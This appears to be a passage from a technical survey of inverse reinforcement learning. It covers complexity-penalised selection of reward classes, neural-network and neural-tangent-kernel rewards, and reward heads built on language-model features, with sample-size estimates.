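R(F) is built from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely functions in a class can match random signs (+1 or −1) at the data points. A flexible class can match almost any pattern of signs, so it receives a large penalty. For a weighted sum of features, the penalty is proportional to the size of the features and shrinks as 1/√M, so small datasets favour simple classes.

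They prove that, with high probability, the chosen reward's true error is at most

min over r of { true error of r + 4R(class of r) } + a term that shrinks as 1/√M

The method therefore does nearly as well as if someone had known the best trade-off in advance. The bound is loose because the penalty sums contributions from every pair of time steps. With 50 steps and γ = 0.9, the discount weights in that sum total about 410, so the multiplier is still large with 1,000 trajectories.

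Qu and colleagues tested the method on a control problem whose true reward is quadratic in the state and the action. The five candidate classes were nested sets of polynomials, and the third was the smallest that contained the true reward. In 50 trials with 1,000 trajectories each, the method usually chose the third class and occasionally one of the two simpler ones. The test favoured the method because the candidates included the right class and the form of the expert's policy was known.

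They suggest Gaussian RKHS classes with norm at most B as other candidates, but did not test them. Their bound for weighted sums extends directly to this case and gives a complexity of at most B/√M at each time step, whatever the kernel width. For the driver's reward, B must be at least 1.54 at width 0.5, 2.84 at width 1 and 8.77 at width 2. The penalty would therefore favour the narrowest kernel, which comes closest to giving each situation its own reward. This measure of complexity does not reflect how poorly a narrow kernel generalises to new situations.

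Choosing the simplest class of rewards that explains the behaviour can also select the wrong reward, such as the additive one that fits perfectly on the road where speed affects the police. Any criterion that favours fit and penalises complexity will select the additive class over the larger class that contains the true reward, however much data there is. Testing on held-out demonstrations would not reveal the mistake unless they came from a different road.

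### Neural network rewards

In 2015, Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced the weighted sum in maximum entropy IRL with a neural network, whose layers learn their own features. The change to the algorithm is small. If w lists the network's weights, the chain rule gives the gradient of the log-likelihood as

Σ ( ρ_E(z) − ρ_w(z) ) · ∂r_w(z)/∂w, summing over all state-action pairs z

where ρ_w is the occupancy measure of the policy for the current reward. The difference in occupancy is the same one that drives the fixed-feature and kernel fits. Their method matched the best existing ones on standard benchmarks and did better on one with a rapidly varying reward. Evaluating the network takes the same time however many demonstrations there are, while a kernel reward slows down if every demonstration adds anchors.

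The log-likelihood is concave in the reward values but not in the network's weights w, because the reward values are a nonlinear function of w. The gradient can be zero while the expert's and the learned policy's occupancy measures still differ, because the differences can cancel when weighted by ∂r/∂w and summed. Convergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy matches the expert's features, and different starting weights can lead to different rewards. The network also has no simple counterpart to the RKHS norm for bounding how fast the reward changes.

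Very wide networks recover some of these guarantees. With suitable scaling, each weight barely moves during training, so the reward stays close to

r_w(z) ≈ r₀(z) + ∇r₀(z) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ is the starting point, r₀ is the reward there and ∇r₀ is its gradient with respect to the weights. This is linear in w, with ∇r₀(z) as a fixed list of features, and the inner product of two such lists is called the neural tangent kernel. The fit is then concave again. Vakili and Olkhovskaya treat kernel methods as a step towards understanding deep learning for this reason, and note that these kernels generate the same function spaces as Matérn kernels of matching smoothness.

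But a network in this regime no longer learns features, and learning them was the reason for using a network. A network of practical width does learn features, but the kernel's guarantees then hold only approximately or not at all. Networks also extrapolate differently. One built from rectified linear units, a common choice, eventually becomes linear along any straight line leading away from the data, so its reward can grow without bound.

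### Rewards from language models

Language models provide features already learned from other data. A reward head is a weighted sum of the model's last-layer activations, so if training changes only the head, the result is a fixed-feature reward. *Fast Rates* explicitly allows features from pretrained representations, so its results apply to this case.

The theory also suits text generation, because adding a chosen word to a text has only one possible result. For a fixed prompt and a last layer of 4,096 numbers, the effective dimension is 4,096 if the class contains the true reward and none of the numbers is redundant. The large-sample formula then gives about 20,000 demonstrations for an expected divergence of 0.1 per text. Random prompts can raise that figure. Fitting the head exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so the learner has to approximate the sum by sampling.

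If training adjusts the whole network, the features change along with the head. The reward can then express distinctions that the original features did not capture, but the problem is no longer concave and the rate no longer applies. GRACE, which has a language model write the reward as a program, also lacks these guarantees.

Fine-tuning a language model directly on demonstrations is also a form of IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to IRL over rewards of the form log π(a | s). One of the two rewards in the traffic example had this form. Learning a separate reward has a statistical advantage over fine-tuning when the reward has a simple form and the policy does not. If the reward and the policy each have d features and the environment is deterministic, both errors are proportional to d/n, so the better choice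 is the one that needs fewer features to describe the expert.
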